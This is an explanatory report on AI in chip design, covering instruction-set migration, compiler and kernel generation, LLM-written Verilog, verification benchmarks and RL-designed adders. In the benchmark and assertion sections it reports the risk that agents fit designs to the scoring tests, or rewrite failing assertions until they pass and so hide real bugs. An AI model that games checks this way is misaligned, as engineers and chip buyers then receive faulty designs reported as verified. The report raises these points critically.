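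Google's recent move from x86 to Arm processors suggests that changing instruction sets has become easier. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 38,156 recorded changes to the company's software. Only about 1% of them adapted code to Arm, although Google's teams had expected the code itself to be difficult. Another 84% updated build and configuration files, often by a single line, and ordinary scripts made most of those changes. By the time of the study, Google had ported about 30,000 of more than 100,000 software packages.

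Christopher and colleagues also built an AI agent to repair software that failed to build or pass its tests on Arm. They undid 245 past changes one at a time and asked the agent to fix each resulting problem. It succeeded in 30% of cases using a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. Fast vector code, which processes several values with one instruction, remained hard to port because repeatedly trying to fix build errors isn't enough.

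The study concludes that migrating a large body of software no longer takes a prohibitive amount of work. But Google's migration was easier because it had the source code for its programs, and Arm already had good compilers, operating systems and libraries. A company that invents an instruction set has to create these first. Its customers may also own programs without having the source code, and those programs need software to translate their instructions. Apple used such a translator, Rosetta, when it moved its computers to Arm.

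### Can AI write the missing software?

If AI could write compilers and low-level code cheaply, new instruction sets would be easier to support. Frostbite's creators took this approach, having their AI systems work on its compiler as well as its hardware. *Large Processor Chip Model* (2025) proposes using a language model as the compiler, to translate programs directly into new instructions, but acknowledges that the translation is error-prone. According to *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), language models used as compilers do not yet outperform existing compilers.

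Models can also help write a conventional compiler. LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler, uses a separate backend to produce the final commands for each instruction set. *The New Compiler Stack* describes a system that learned from existing backends and could draft over 60% of the functions in a backend without human help. Engineers would still have to complete and check the rest, but only once for all the programs that use the compiler.

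More evidence comes from AI accelerators, which often have their own instruction sets and little existing software. Developers write small programs for them, called kernels, that perform operations such as matrix multiplication. Language models have difficulty writing kernels for unfamiliar chips. *NKI-Agent* (Tang, Huan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on kernels for Amazon's AI chips, and the model scored 6% with one attempt and no tools.

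In *Contour*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that giving an agent a compiler helps more than asking it to write every instruction. Agents that worked from documentation and simulator feedback produced correct kernels for 17 of 38 tasks on two accelerators. On one, the agents used about four times as many tokens repairing code and working out the machine's rules as they did making correct code faster.

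In Contour, the agent chooses settings, such as how to divide a calculation into smaller blocks, and the compiler writes the instructions. Contour produced correct kernels for all 38 tasks. They ran 1.17 times as fast as kernels from one accelerator's expert-written library and 1.46 times as fast as kernels from the other accelerator's compiler. Much of the improvement in reliability comes from the compiler, which doesn't have to be written by a language model. Jain et al. (2025), in *Automatically Generating ML Compiler Backends from Tensor Accelerator ISA Descriptions*, had already generated backends for seven accelerators from formal descriptions of their instruction sets.

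Agents can also learn a chip's rules by experimenting with it. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) describes agents that summarised the documentation for a FuriosaAI accelerator, measured the chip's behaviour with small test programs and recorded which code its compiler accepted. The agents optimised three kernels for a language model in 12 days, while sharing a scarce device with other users.

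Developers need working versions of many operations on a new chip before they spend weeks speeding up a few. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Meta that is meant to provide this broad coverage. It generates kernels for PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework, and tests them on Meta's own chips or on simulations of future ones. Developers could therefore have much of the software ready before the chip arrives, and the team hopes eventually to generate a complete set of kernels overnight.

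This approach suits accelerators because developers can test each operation against a known result. A new general-purpose processor would also need an operating system, drivers and debugging tools, and a mistake in its compiler could introduce errors into any program built with it.

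## How well does AI write the logic of a chip?

A new cache policy or instruction becomes a circuit only after someone describes it in RTL, and language models can now draft that code. On CVDP, a demanding benchmark from NVIDIA, the best model of mid-2025 solved between a third and a half of the RTL problems, depending on the type of problem. By late 2026, AI agents were passing more than nine in ten. But some faulty circuits pass the tests behind these scores, and the tests rarely measure a circuit's speed or size.

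### Three lines that look right

Here is a first attempt at the multiply-and-add unit, for whole numbers:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk) begin
    product <= a * b;
    result  <= product + c;
end
```

The opening line makes everything inside it run each time the clock signal rises. In Verilog, the symbol `<=` makes both assignments take effect together, so `result` uses the product from the previous cycle, whereas in most programming languages it would use the product computed just before it. Suppose a, b and c are 2, 3 and 4 in one cycle and 5, 6 and 7 in the next. The unit should return 2 × 3 + 4 = 10, but it adds the old product to the new c and returns 6 + 7 = 13. An engineer would fix this by storing c for a cycle as well.

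Writing `=` instead of `<=` would also give 10, because `=` assignments take effect in order. But the multiplication and addition would then have to finish within the same clock cycle, which limits the clock speed. Both repairs pass simulation, and only synthesis shows how each affects the hardware. The code must also give `product` enough bits. If a and b have 8 bits each, their product needs 16, and an 8-bit `product` would lose the upper half.

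Language models make mistakes of this kind even when they have learned the algorithm. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced CVDP, describes a model's attempt at a sorting circuit. The model mixed the two kinds of assignment, left out a bounds check and updated a counter one cycle late in every pass. Sorting N items takes N passes, so the circuit finished N cycles later than the specification allowed.

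Models also have much less Verilog to learn from. *HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard code collections hold 100 to 1,000 times fewer files in Verilog and its extension SystemVerilog than in Python. Zang and colleagues report that general-purpose models often split common Verilog keywords such as `always` and `posedge` into several tokens, so a long design takes up more of the model's input than it needs to.

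### An agent that reads waveforms

An agent can simulate the code it writes, notice errors and repair them, which a model that writes a module in one go cannot do. *VerilogCoder* (Ho, Ren and Khailany, 2024) describes an early example built at NVIDIA.

VerilogCoder first splits the specification into small tasks. It also extracts the signals, the rules for how they change and any worked examples, and links them to the tasks in a graph. This gives the model the relevant details when it writes each piece of code. A second copy of the model compares the code with the task and uses a compiler to catch syntax errors.

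A debugging agent then simulates the module with a testbench, a program that feeds in test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected values. The simulator reports how many outputs were wrong and when the first error occurred, but not the cause. To find it, the agent calls a tool that traces the code back from the wrong output to the signals that feed it, then to the signals that feed those. The tool prints these signals' values over time as a table, a text version of the waveforms engineers look at. For the unit above, the table would show that `result` became 13 when `product` was 6 and `c` was 7, which points to the missing delay. The agent edits the code and simulates again.

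VerilogCoder, an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, solved 94.2% of the 156 problems in VerilogEval-Human v2, compared with 60.3% for GPT-4 Turbo alone. With a simpler planner and no tracing tool, the agent solved 66.7%. Adding only the tracing tool raised this to 78.2%, switching only to the graph-based planner raised it to 74.4%, and making both changes raised it to 94.2%. The full system used about 13 times as many tokens as the model alone. Its debugging agent also used the same testbench that decided the final score, an advantage the model alone did not have.

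### From exercises to CVDP

VerilogEval uses small, self-contained problems drawn from HDLBits, a collection of Verilog exercises. RTLLM, the other standard benchmark of those years, grew from 29 designs to 50 and also compares power, performance and area after synthesis. Neither benchmark still distinguishes good systems from better ones. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called HORIZON that solved every problem in the current versions of both within two rounds of repair.

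NVIDIA built CVDP to be harder. About 35 hardware engineers wrote 1,313 problems, and the 783 that passed quality checks fall into 13 types. Some require the model to write or edit RTL by completing unfinished code, writing a module from a specification, changing a module, combining existing ones, fixing a bug, or cleaning up code and making it smaller or faster. Others require testbenches and related checks, or test whether the model understands code it reads.

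When the benchmark was released, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, solving 34% of the single-turn code problems on one attempt. It did best at fixing bugs (53%) and writing modules from specifications (48%), and worst at writing the part of a testbench that checks outputs (6%).

*Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde, 2026) tested newer models in the spring of 2026. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, solved 58.6% of the single-turn problems in CVDP. CVDP also has agentic problems, in which the model explores a small project and edits the files itself. Gemini scored 47.4% on these when it received everything in one prompt and 42.4% as a simple agent with a compiler and a simulator. Its score rose to 47.6% when the agent's instructions required it to read every file, plan its changes and then check them. The simple agent seldom used the simulator,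 which limited how much the simulator could help. It ran a simulation in 27% of its correct attempts and 8% of its failed ones.

### The best scores of late 2026

Scores rose much further once agents could learn from the official tests. Yu and colleagues let GPT-5.3 repair its designs over many rounds, and in each round it could read the output of the same tests that decided its score. It reached 100% in all nine CVDP categories they tried, including testbench writing. Only 3.2% of the code-completion problems passed after the first round, and the agent needed 82 rounds to pass them all. Yu and colleagues warn that such an agent may fit its code to the tests instead of the specification, and they do not regard agentic hardware design as solved.

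*ChipArc* (Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026), from the Belgian research centre imec, is more informative because it also looks for errors in designs that had passed. The system uses Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to write and repair the code. An ordinary program, rather than the model, runs the tests and keeps a change only if the results improve. When repairs stall, the system starts again with a new design. In 18 cases where the first series of repairs had failed, a fresh start solved 12, while using the same budget for more repairs solved 5.

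| Part of CVDP | Problems | Passed official tests | Passed with added tests | Model cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 302 | 286 | 275 | $1.04 |
| Agentic, small projects | 92 | 88.7 (mean of three runs) | 87.3 | $1.19 |
| Agentic, large code repositories | 75 | 73 | 64 | $1.74 |

Kimi K3's first drafts passed 182 of the 302 single-turn problems, or 60%. That is close to Gemini's 58.6% from the spring, so most of the rise to 95% came from testing and repair. A stronger model might need fewer repairs.

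### Wrong designs that pass

Wang and colleagues examined 448 designs that had passed the official CVDP tests. For 216 of them, they had a reference version, such as the original code before someone inserted the bug, and searched mathematically for inputs that would make the two versions behave differently. They also reran many of the official tests with new random inputs. At least 31 of the 448 designs were wrong. One network receiver marked every valid packet as faulty. A processor core raised an error on every store instruction whose address offset had a certain bit set.

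The problem was worst in the large repositories, where at least 13 of the 46 designs that Wang and colleagues could compare were wrong, although the error in one of the 13 only made the design slower. They turned many of the errors into new tests, which produced the lower scores in the table. Because these tests target ChipArc's mistakes, they are a poor measure of how many errors other systems make.

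The official tests are too weak in places. When the team deliberately made small changes to passing designs, the CVDP tests caught 74% of the changes that altered a circuit's behaviour. Six of the test programs could not report a failure. The tests in ChipBench, a smaller benchmark with designs from open-source processors, caught 93% of such changes. ChipArc solved an average of 38.3 of ChipBench's 43 usable problems.

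Scores would be easier to trust if the tests an agent uses for feedback were separate from the tests that score its final design. In *When to Test, Repair, or Regenerate* (2026), the system writes its own tests and uses them to choose among its designs, and the official testbench scores only the final choice. This is closer to how a design team works, because the team doesn't start with a finished testbench.

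Earlier benchmarks drew largely on public code repositories, so a model could have seen a problem or its solution during training. The CVDP engineers lowered that risk by writing their problems from scratch, and the public file of agentic coding problems contains no solutions. But the problems have been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on them.

### Existing codebases

CVDP normally gives the model only the files it needs, and the average prompt is shorter than 8,000 tokens in every category. Engineers more often change a design with hundreds of files and have to work out which ones matter. HWE-Bench tests this skill with 417 bugs that developers had fixed in six open-source projects. The agent gets a bug report and the whole codebase, and its repair has to pass a simulation.

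The best agent, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex tool, fixed 70.7% of the bugs at an average cost of $1.81 per attempt. It fixed more than 90% in three of the smaller projects but only 64% in OpenTitan, a security chip with 1.5 million lines of code. It did no better on Rocket Chip, which has 47,000 lines, so size doesn't fully explain the difference. Many of Rocket Chip's bugs concern how its parts fit together, and the error tends to appear in a different module from the one that causes it.

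Agents often edited the module where the error appeared instead of the one that caused it. In the Ibex processor, for example, they changed the controller to fix how illegal instructions were reported, although the wrong data came from the instruction-fetch stage. In OpenTitan, several agents corrected the RTL but did not update the separate files that describe the chip's registers, so the design still failed. None of the seven models tested could fix 45 of the bugs. These models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. But the developers' fixes are public, so some models may have already seen them.

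### Correct code can be slow

Most of these tests check only whether a circuit produces the right values at the right time. Wang and colleagues show that a circuit can do this and still be slow. They asked Kimi K3 for an encryption accelerator, and its first design passed all the official tests without repair. It took 229 clock cycles per operation, and each cycle had to last 20.35 ns, partly because the design completed each division within one cycle.

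The agents then revised the design one change at a time, and the controller kept a change only if it passed all the checks and improved the measured area or speed. The final version divides in several short steps. It uses 68% less area and completes an operation in about 60 cycles of 1.47 ns each, or 0.09 microseconds. The original took 4.7 microseconds, so the new circuit is about 53 times as fast. The search cost $55 in model fees. An experienced engineer would probably not have started from such a slow design, and Wang and colleagues do not compare the agents' work with an engineer's.

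Feedback on power, area and timing takes much longer to get than a simulation result. Yu and colleagues estimate that it can take days or weeks for a large design. An agent that needs 82 attempts to write a correct module would not have time for that many more to improve the module's speed.

### Engineers' hours

Pass rates do not show how much time an engineer saves, because somebody still has to write a precise specification, read the result and fit it into the rest of the chip. Lahti and colleagues compared development times for high-level synthesis, but nobody seems to have published similar measurements of design teams that use language models to write RTL.

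The closest figure comes from MEIC, an agent that repairs faulty RTL. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 115 systems, cites a result from MEIC's creators that the agent debugged up to 48 times faster than experienced engineers. That is a best case, on a test set of 178 faulty variants of RTLLM's small designs, and it excludes the time needed to write the specification or review the repair.

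Vendors offer even less evidence of time savings. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens all sell agents for RTL work, but the announcements that Liu and colleagues summarise describe features, not measured savings. NVIDIA's *Configurable Graph-Based Task Solving with the Marco Multi-AI Agent Framework* cites large time savings, including a 60-fold speedup in analysing timing reports, but gives only the pass rate for VerilogCoder.

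Zang and colleagues put verification at 60% to 70% of a typical development cycle, so most of the work would remain even if AI wrote RTL instantly. Engineers may also take longer to check code they did not write.

### Too few good designs to learn from

Chip companies treat their best RTL as a trade secret, and much of the public RTL is repetitive or unsuitable for training. *ACE-RTL* (Deng, Yu et al., 2026) collected about five million RTL files from public sources. It kept 157,000 of them, about 3%, after removing duplicates, machine-generated code, files of extreme length, files with syntax errors and anything too similar to the benchmarks.

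They then had language models turn these files into 1.7 million training examples. For some, the model wrote a specification to match an existing design. For others, it removed a feature or inserted a bug, so that the original file became the correct answer to an editing or debugging task. A language model judged whether each specification matched its code, and the team discarded the poor matches. This takes fewer resources than simulating every example, but it may miss some errors.

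The resulting model solved 65% of CVDP's problems about changing existing code in one attempt, compared with 44% for GPT-5. On the other three types of problem, it led the best general-purpose model by less than two percentage points. With simulation feedback and several attempts, the full ACE-RTL system solved 81% to 96% of the problems, depending on the type.

Models can also learn from the design tools. *RTL-Interact* (2026) trains models that call these tools while they work. Reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's CVDP score by 5.4 percentage points and the larger model's by 6.2. The larger model reached 48.7% on one attempt, two points above DeepSeek-V3.2, the much larger model whose examples it had learned from.

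General-purpose models have been catching up with specialised ones. A reduced version of ACE-RTL still solved an average of 83.3 of the 92 agentic problems when Wang and colleagues replaced its specialised model with Kimi K3. Liu and colleagues find that 88 of 115 systems add tools and feedback around a model, while 23 retrain the model itself.

A chip company can also train a model on material that outsiders lack. NVIDIA's *ChipNeMo* (2023) was an early attempt to adapt a language model to industrial chip design. According to *ChipAlign* (2024), NVIDIA further trained Meta's LLaMA2 on 24 billion tokens of chip-design documents and code, then fine-tuned it on about 57,000 examples. In tests that did not include writing RTL, the largest version beat GPT-4 at answering engineers' questions and writing scripts for EDA tools, and came close at summarising bugs.

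Factories' design data, company methods and tool versions can change from week to week, too fast for retraining to keep up. Zang and colleagues therefore consider it essential for industrial agents to look up current documents as they work. These documents are harder to search than ordinary text, because a search program may separate a table of circuit delays from its headings or a design rule from the footnote that limits it.

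## Can AI check that a chip design is correct?

AI can write RTL in minutes, but engineers still have to find out whether it is correct before the factory makes the chip. Language models now help with this too, by writing tests, turning requirements into a form that software can check, and tracing failures to their causes. In one 2026 experiment, they exposed 41 bugs that an established set of tests had missed, but about half of the checks they wrote were wrong. Even a mathematical proof cannot show that a team chose the right requirement.

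### Half of a project's time

Trying every input is impossible even for a small circuit. The single-precision multiply-and-add unit takes three 32-bit numbers, which gives 2⁹⁶ combinations. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 2.5 trillion years. Circuits that store data are even harder to test, because their output also depends on earlier inputs. Each extra bit of storage doubles the number of possible states, so 100 bits allow about 10³⁰ states.

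A missed bug can be very expensive. The factory prints each layer of a chip through a patterned plate called a mask, and fixing the circuit requires new masks for the layers that change. The factory then has to make new wafers, which takes months. Engineers call this second run a respin. Visibl, a startup that sells software to prevent such mistakes, says a late respin costs $5 million to $20 million, according to YesPress' *Visibl Semiconductors (YC W26)* (2026).

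Siemens, which sells verification tools, regularly surveys the industry with the Wilson Research Group. The latest survey had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on custom chips and the rest on FPGAs. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that verification took roughly half of project time and that most projects were late. Zang and colleagues put the share higher, at over 60% of the design cycle. Only 5% of the custom-chip participants reported first-silicon success, meaning the first manufactured version was good enough for production. In 2024 the figure was 14.4%, according to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

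The long-term decline is harder to measure. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives a historical first-time success rate of about 30%, followed by 24% in the 2022 survey. But Siemens changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* advises caution when comparing exact figures from before and after the change. The 2026 survey also drew many people who work on processors and AI accelerators, which are especially complex. Not every respin is unexpected, since some large chipmakers plan for as many as four.

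### A request that waits too long

Suppose four units on a chip share one memory port. A circuit called an arbiter grants one request per cycle, in order of arrival, and the specification requires it to grant every request within three cycles. Engineers can write this requirement as an assertion, a statement about the circuit that software can check:

```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
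    req |-> ##[1:3] grant);
```

The first line applies the check at every rising clock edge except during a reset. The second requires that if `req` is 1, `grant` must be 1 in at least one of the next three cycles. Each unit has its own pair of signals and its own copy of the assertion.

This arbiter has a bug. If all four units make a request in the same cycle, the last one waits four cycles. A simulator reports the failure only if a test creates that situation. If each unit independently makes a request in one cycle out of 1,000, all four make one in the same cycle about once in 10¹² cycles. A simulation of a billion cycles would then have roughly a 0.1% chance of exposing the bug.

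Verification teams reduce this risk with coverage targets, which are lists of situations the tests must reach. The coverage report will show that no test has tried "four requests at once" only if someone put that situation on the list. Otherwise, coverage can reach 100% while the bug remains.

A formal verification tool treats the inputs as unknowns and analyzes every state the circuit can reach after a reset, so it does not need a test for each situation. Here it would return a counterexample, a cycle-by-cycle trace in which all four requests arrive together. The team would have to change the arbiter or relax the requirement. If the requirement allows four cycles, and each unit waits for its grant before making another request, the tool can prove that the arbiter is never late.

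Formal tools can run out of time on large designs, because the number of states grows so quickly. A proof also covers only the stated requirement. An arbiter that granted all four requests at once would satisfy the assertion above, even though the units would collide at the memory port. The team needs another assertion to forbid simultaneous grants. And if a wiring mistake kept `req` at 0, the assertion would hold without ever checking a grant, which engineers call a vacuous proof.

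### What AI does in verification

In the 2026 survey, 82.8% of participants reported using AI beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly across verification, according to Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*. The survey counted older machine learning and optimisation methods as AI, as well as language models. Participants mostly used AI for debugging, writing tests and testbenches, and analysing coverage. They reported higher productivity and faster debugging, and their main obstacles were connecting AI to existing tools, poor data, and lack of trust. First-silicon success has fallen despite this widespread use, though the survey did not measure how projects would have fared without AI.

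Researchers have built agents for each of these jobs. Zang and colleagues describe Saarthi, which turns a specification into a verification plan, and PRO-V-R1, which writes Python programs that generate test inputs and explore rare cases. FVDebug traces a formal tool's counterexample back through a graph of causes to the lines of RTL responsible. VerilogCoder's tracing tool does a similar job for failed simulations.

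AI can also help engineers use formal tools. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) presents a system that checks whether an assertion is meaningful, chooses a proof engine and uses the traces to explain failures. Conventional software still produces the proof, so a bad suggestion from the model may waste time but cannot make a false statement provable.

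Language models are better at correcting an assertion's syntax than its logic. In *From Language to Logic* (2026), an agent wrote assertions from specifications and revised them using the formal tool's error messages. It corrected 59.3% of the syntax failures. But of 101 specifications for which the tool had disproved at least one assertion, the agent fully repaired only 20.

### How many AI-written assertions are wrong?

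*LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (Mali and Karfa, 2026) compares three systems that use language models to write assertions. It reports how many assertions a formal tool could prove for a UART, a simple serial port. For two other designs, it reports the number of vacuous assertions, which hold without testing anything.

| System | Proven, UART | Vacuous, I²C interface | Vacuous, GA_68 design |
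|---|---|---|---|
| AssertLLM | 29 of 249 (12%) | not tested | not tested |
| AssertionForge | 27 of 253 (11%) | 58 of 256 (23%) | 75 of 224 (33%) |
| SANGAM | 107 of 276 (39%) | 72 of 245 (29%) | 39 of 180 (22%) |

Many of the vacuous assertions used signal names that did not exist in the RTL. They also inflated the coverage figures, so a team could believe it had checked much more of the design than it had.

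SANGAM proved more assertions mainly because it used the formal tool's output to rewrite the ones that failed. This is useful when the RTL is correct but risky on an unfinished design, because a failing assertion may indicate a real bug, and an agent that rewrites the assertion until it passes will hide that bug.

Writing assertions from the RTL carries a similar risk. Mali and Karfa gave a language model a four-bit adder with a faulty carry. In each one-bit stage, the carry should be 1 whenever at least two of the three inputs are 1, but the faulty circuit produced 0 in two of those four cases. The model wrote 14 assertions from this code, and only five held for the correct adder. Some of the others included the bug, so the faulty circuit would have passed them.

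Specifications are a better source, but vague ones lead to weak checks. When Mali and Karfa made the adder's specification less clear, the model wrote 15 assertions from a moderately vague version and eight from a very vague one. The formal tool proved all of them, but they covered only 15.9% and 7.5% of the design. Assertions can therefore have a high proof rate and still check little of the design.

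Some proven assertions also appear to contradict the specification. *SpecAlign* (Imperial and Zheng, 2026) used a language model to compare assertions with the designs' specifications. Of 152 assertions proven by a formal tool, the model classified 55 as following from the specification, 46 as contradicting it and 51 as going beyond it. These classifications are uncertain, because the model also approved 23 assertions that failed on designs the researchers treated as correct. One true assertion was useless because it only checked that the clock signal had a known value when the clock rose.

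### Finding bugs after every test has passed

*Verify the Verifier* (Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn et al., 2026) used language models to look for bugs that existing tests had missed in four blocks of OpenTitan, the open-source security chip. It kept OpenTitan's own test systems, which use a scoreboard to compare the circuit's outputs with those of a reference model. Scoreboards can have large gaps. For example, the one for the pulse generator discards any pulse whose period differs from the expected value, so a bug that changes the period goes unnoticed.

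The researchers inserted 564 bugs, and 241 of the altered designs passed every test they ran. After removing duplicates, harmless changes, bugs the tests never triggered and cases their tools could not handle, they had 68 left to study.

The system reran the passing tests and recorded every signal, including those inside the circuit. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared the recording with the specification and listed anything that seemed to conflict. It did not see the RTL at this step, so it could not mistake the code for the requirement. The model then wrote assertions from the list, using an excerpt of the RTL for signal names and conditions. A formal tool checked the assertions, and the model wrote a test to reproduce each failure.

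The researchers counted a bug as found only if an assertion failed on the altered design and the tool proved it non-vacuously on the original. The system found 41 of the 68 bugs, compared with 11 when the model wrote assertions without the recordings. It took a median of 9.6 minutes per design. Some of the remaining 27 changes may not have violated any written requirement. Others removed a behaviour, such as an alert that should have sounded, and a missing event is harder to notice than a wrong value. The team ran each test with only one random seed, so more simulation might have caught some of the 68 bugs.

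The system wrote 167 assertions that reached the formal tool. Of these, 71 caught a bug and 86 were wrong, meaning they failed on the original design. The other 10 were vacuous, undecided or true of both designs.

Most of the 86 correctly expressed a documented requirement that OpenTitan's RTL did not follow. For example, the documentation for the pattern generator describes disabling a channel as a reset, but the RTL lets the channel finish its pattern first. This mismatch caused all 31 wrong assertions for the block. When Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues ran the first step on the unaltered designs, it reported nine anomalies, all of them real contradictions between the documentation and the code.

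The experiment used the original RTL to determine which assertions were wrong. A design team has no bug-free version to check against, so an engineer would have to examine each failure and decide whether the design, the assertion or the documentation was at fault.

### When the design and its tests share a mistake

The requirement to grant a request "within three cycles" could mean counting from the cycle after the request, as the assertion above assumes, or from the cycle of the request itself. Suppose the other units on the chip are designed for the second reading and time out two cycles after the request. A language model that uses the first reading may write an arbiter that sometimes grants a request three cycles after it arrives, along with a test and an assertion that both allow this. Every test will pass and the formal proof will succeed, but the finished chip will sometimes fail.

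Misreadings like this are common in AI-written RTL. *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) found that, apart from mistakes due to weak knowledge of RTL, most errors came from misinterpreting the specification. The causes included ambiguous wording, diagrams and tables the model misread, and circuit concepts it did not understand. The official answer can also be questionable. In one case, the benchmark wrongly failed a model's design for not matching a reference design that included an extra initialisation step.

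Hiding the RTL from the model that writes the tests solves part of the problem. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that writes its testbench from the specification alone, so errors in the RTL cannot carry over into the tests. But the system also turns the specification into a structured description before it writes the RTL, and regenerating the RTL will not fix a mistake in that description. The system can correct the description when a test fails, but no test will fail if the testbench contains the same misreading.

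Asking a model the same question several times has a similar weakness. Imperial and Zheng have the model generate several lines of reasoning for each judgement and take a majority vote. This removes occasional slips, but if the model makes the same misreading most of the time, the majority vote will be wrong too.

An independent reference model offers better protection. For the multiply-and-add unit, engineers can compare its results with those of an established mathematical library that follows the same IEEE standard. The library's programmers worked from the standard long before anyone designed the new unit, so they are unlikely to have made the same mistake. A new accelerator or interface may have no such reference. A team can ask a second person or a different language model to write one, but an ambiguous sentence in the specification can mislead the second writer as well as the first.

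Engineers don't need the specification to check changes to a design they already trust. An equivalence checker compares the old and new versions and tries to prove that they produce the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. This suits AI tools that optimise gates, because the agent can try unusual changes and the checker will catch any that alter the circuit's behaviour. Liu and colleagues describe a workflow in which the layout stage rejects an optimised netlist that fails this check. But if the original circuit is based on a misreading of the specification, an equivalent circuit will contain the same error.

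New designs therefore need someone to review the specification. In *VClare* (2026), a language model looks for flaws in a specification and proposes edits that a person only has to confirm. This takes less work than writing a complete set of tests, which rarely exists this early. The reviewer still has to know what the chip should do, because an edit can be clear and consistent but describe the wrong behavior.

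### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Software can already check automatically whether a netlist matches its RTL, whether a small block satisfies a given assertion, and whether that assertion is vacuous. Language models can suggest assertions and find contradictions in documents. Someone still has to decide which requirements matter and which side of a contradiction is right.

Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that, in the 2024 survey, 70% of respins involved design errors due to changes in the specification. He took this to mean that somebody had misunderstood the specification. More simulation might not have prevented those errors, because the tests may have been based on the same misunderstanding.

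Some requirements involve several parts of a system, and no single team is responsible for them. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes products that fail even though each block is correct, coverage targets are met and formal proofs pass. The failures come from interactions between the hardware, firmware, power management and the programs it runs. In some cases, nobody had stated how these parts should behave together until engineers switched on the first chips.

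## Can AI find better arithmetic circuits and gate networks?

Engineers who optimise gates can use an equivalence checker to confirm that a new circuit computes the same results as the old one. Reinforcement learning has produced adders up to 30% smaller than earlier published designs of the same speed, and LLM agents have improved an open-source synthesis tool by about 8%. But an adder takes up so little of a chip that even a large saving barely changes the chip's total area.

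### An adder as a graph of carries

When people add two numbers by hand, they work from right to left because each column may need a carry from the one before. The simplest adder circuit does the same, so a 64-bit adder of this kind can't compute the last carry until it has computed the 63 before it.

A prefix adder shortens the wait by working out what each column would do with a carry before the carry arrives. A column with two 1s generates a carry. A column with a 1 and a 0 propagates a carry, meaning it passes on any carry it receives. In 0111 + 0001 (7 + 1), the rightmost column generates a carry and the next two propagate it, so the carry reaches the fourth column and the sum is 1000.

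The same idea works for groups of columns. Let G be 1 if a group generates a carry and P be 1 if it propagates one. Two neighbouring groups then combine as follows:

G = G(upper) or (P(upper) and G(lower))

P = P(upper) and P(lower)

The adder can combine the columns in any grouping as long as they stay in order, so it can work on many groups at once. Designers draw each combination as a node in a graph. The number of nodes is a rough guide to area, and the depth (the most nodes on any path from input to output) is a rough guide to delay. Here are three 8-bit adders:

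| Adder | Nodes | Depth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial chain | 7 | 7 | Every carry waits for the previous one |
| Sklansky | 12 | 3 | One node drives four others |
| Kogge-Stone | 17 | 3 | More nodes and more long wires |

By these two numbers, Sklansky's design always beats Kogge-Stone, but it can be slower on silicon. A gate takes longer to switch when it drives more gates, because it has to charge all their inputs and the wires leading to them. In a 64-bit Sklansky adder, one node drives 32 others, so the synthesis tool has to enlarge its gates or add buffers. Most nodes in a Kogge-Stone adder drive only two others, but at 64 bits its last layer needs 32 wires that each cross half the adder. Many other graphs lie between these designs, and the best choice depends on the standard cells and the required speed.

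### PrefixRL

*PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) describes how NVIDIA searched these graphs with reinforcement learning. The program represents an adder as a grid in which each cell stands for a possible node. At each step it adds or deletes a node, and a repair procedure then adds any other nodes the adder needs to work correctly. Each search starts from a serial chain or a Sklansky adder.

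The system scores a step by converting the graph into gates and running a synthesis tool that resizes gates and adds buffers. The reward is the resulting reduction in area and delay. Since a faster adder is usually larger, the team trained agents with 15 different weightings of area and delay and obtained a range of designs.

Training with real synthesis results made a large difference. Roy and colleagues also trained agents with a simple formula instead, which counted the nodes and how many other nodes each one drove. These agents' 32-bit adders beat all the earlier designs in the comparison when scored by that formula, but after synthesis, Sklansky adders reached lower delays with less area.

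Synthesis also made training slow and compute-intensive. Each 64-bit adder took about 36 seconds to score, and a training run needed about 500,000 steps and took five days with many machines working in parallel. NVIDIA's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a total of over 32,000 GPU hours for 64-bit adders, with 256 CPUs supporting each GPU.

At equal delay, the new adders used up to 16.0% less area than earlier published designs at 32 bits and up to 30.2% less at 64 bits. The largest savings came at demanding speed targets. Savings were 2–8% over much of the range at 32 bits and 12–20% for moderately fast adders at 64 bits. NVIDIA's best 64-bit adder was also 25% smaller than one with the same delay from a leading commercial tool.

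NVIDIA's Hopper GPU, announced in 2022, contains nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits, which are copies of far fewer designs. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, said in Communications of the ACM's *AI Reinvents Chip Design* that AI design tools sometimes produce "bizarre ideas that work". NVIDIA did not report how much area or power the circuits saved across the whole GPU.

### Newer searches for adders and multipliers

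PrefixRL needs retraining for each adder width, and Roy and colleagues assumed that all input bits arrive at the same time. Later researchers have tried to remove both limits and reduce the computation the search needs.

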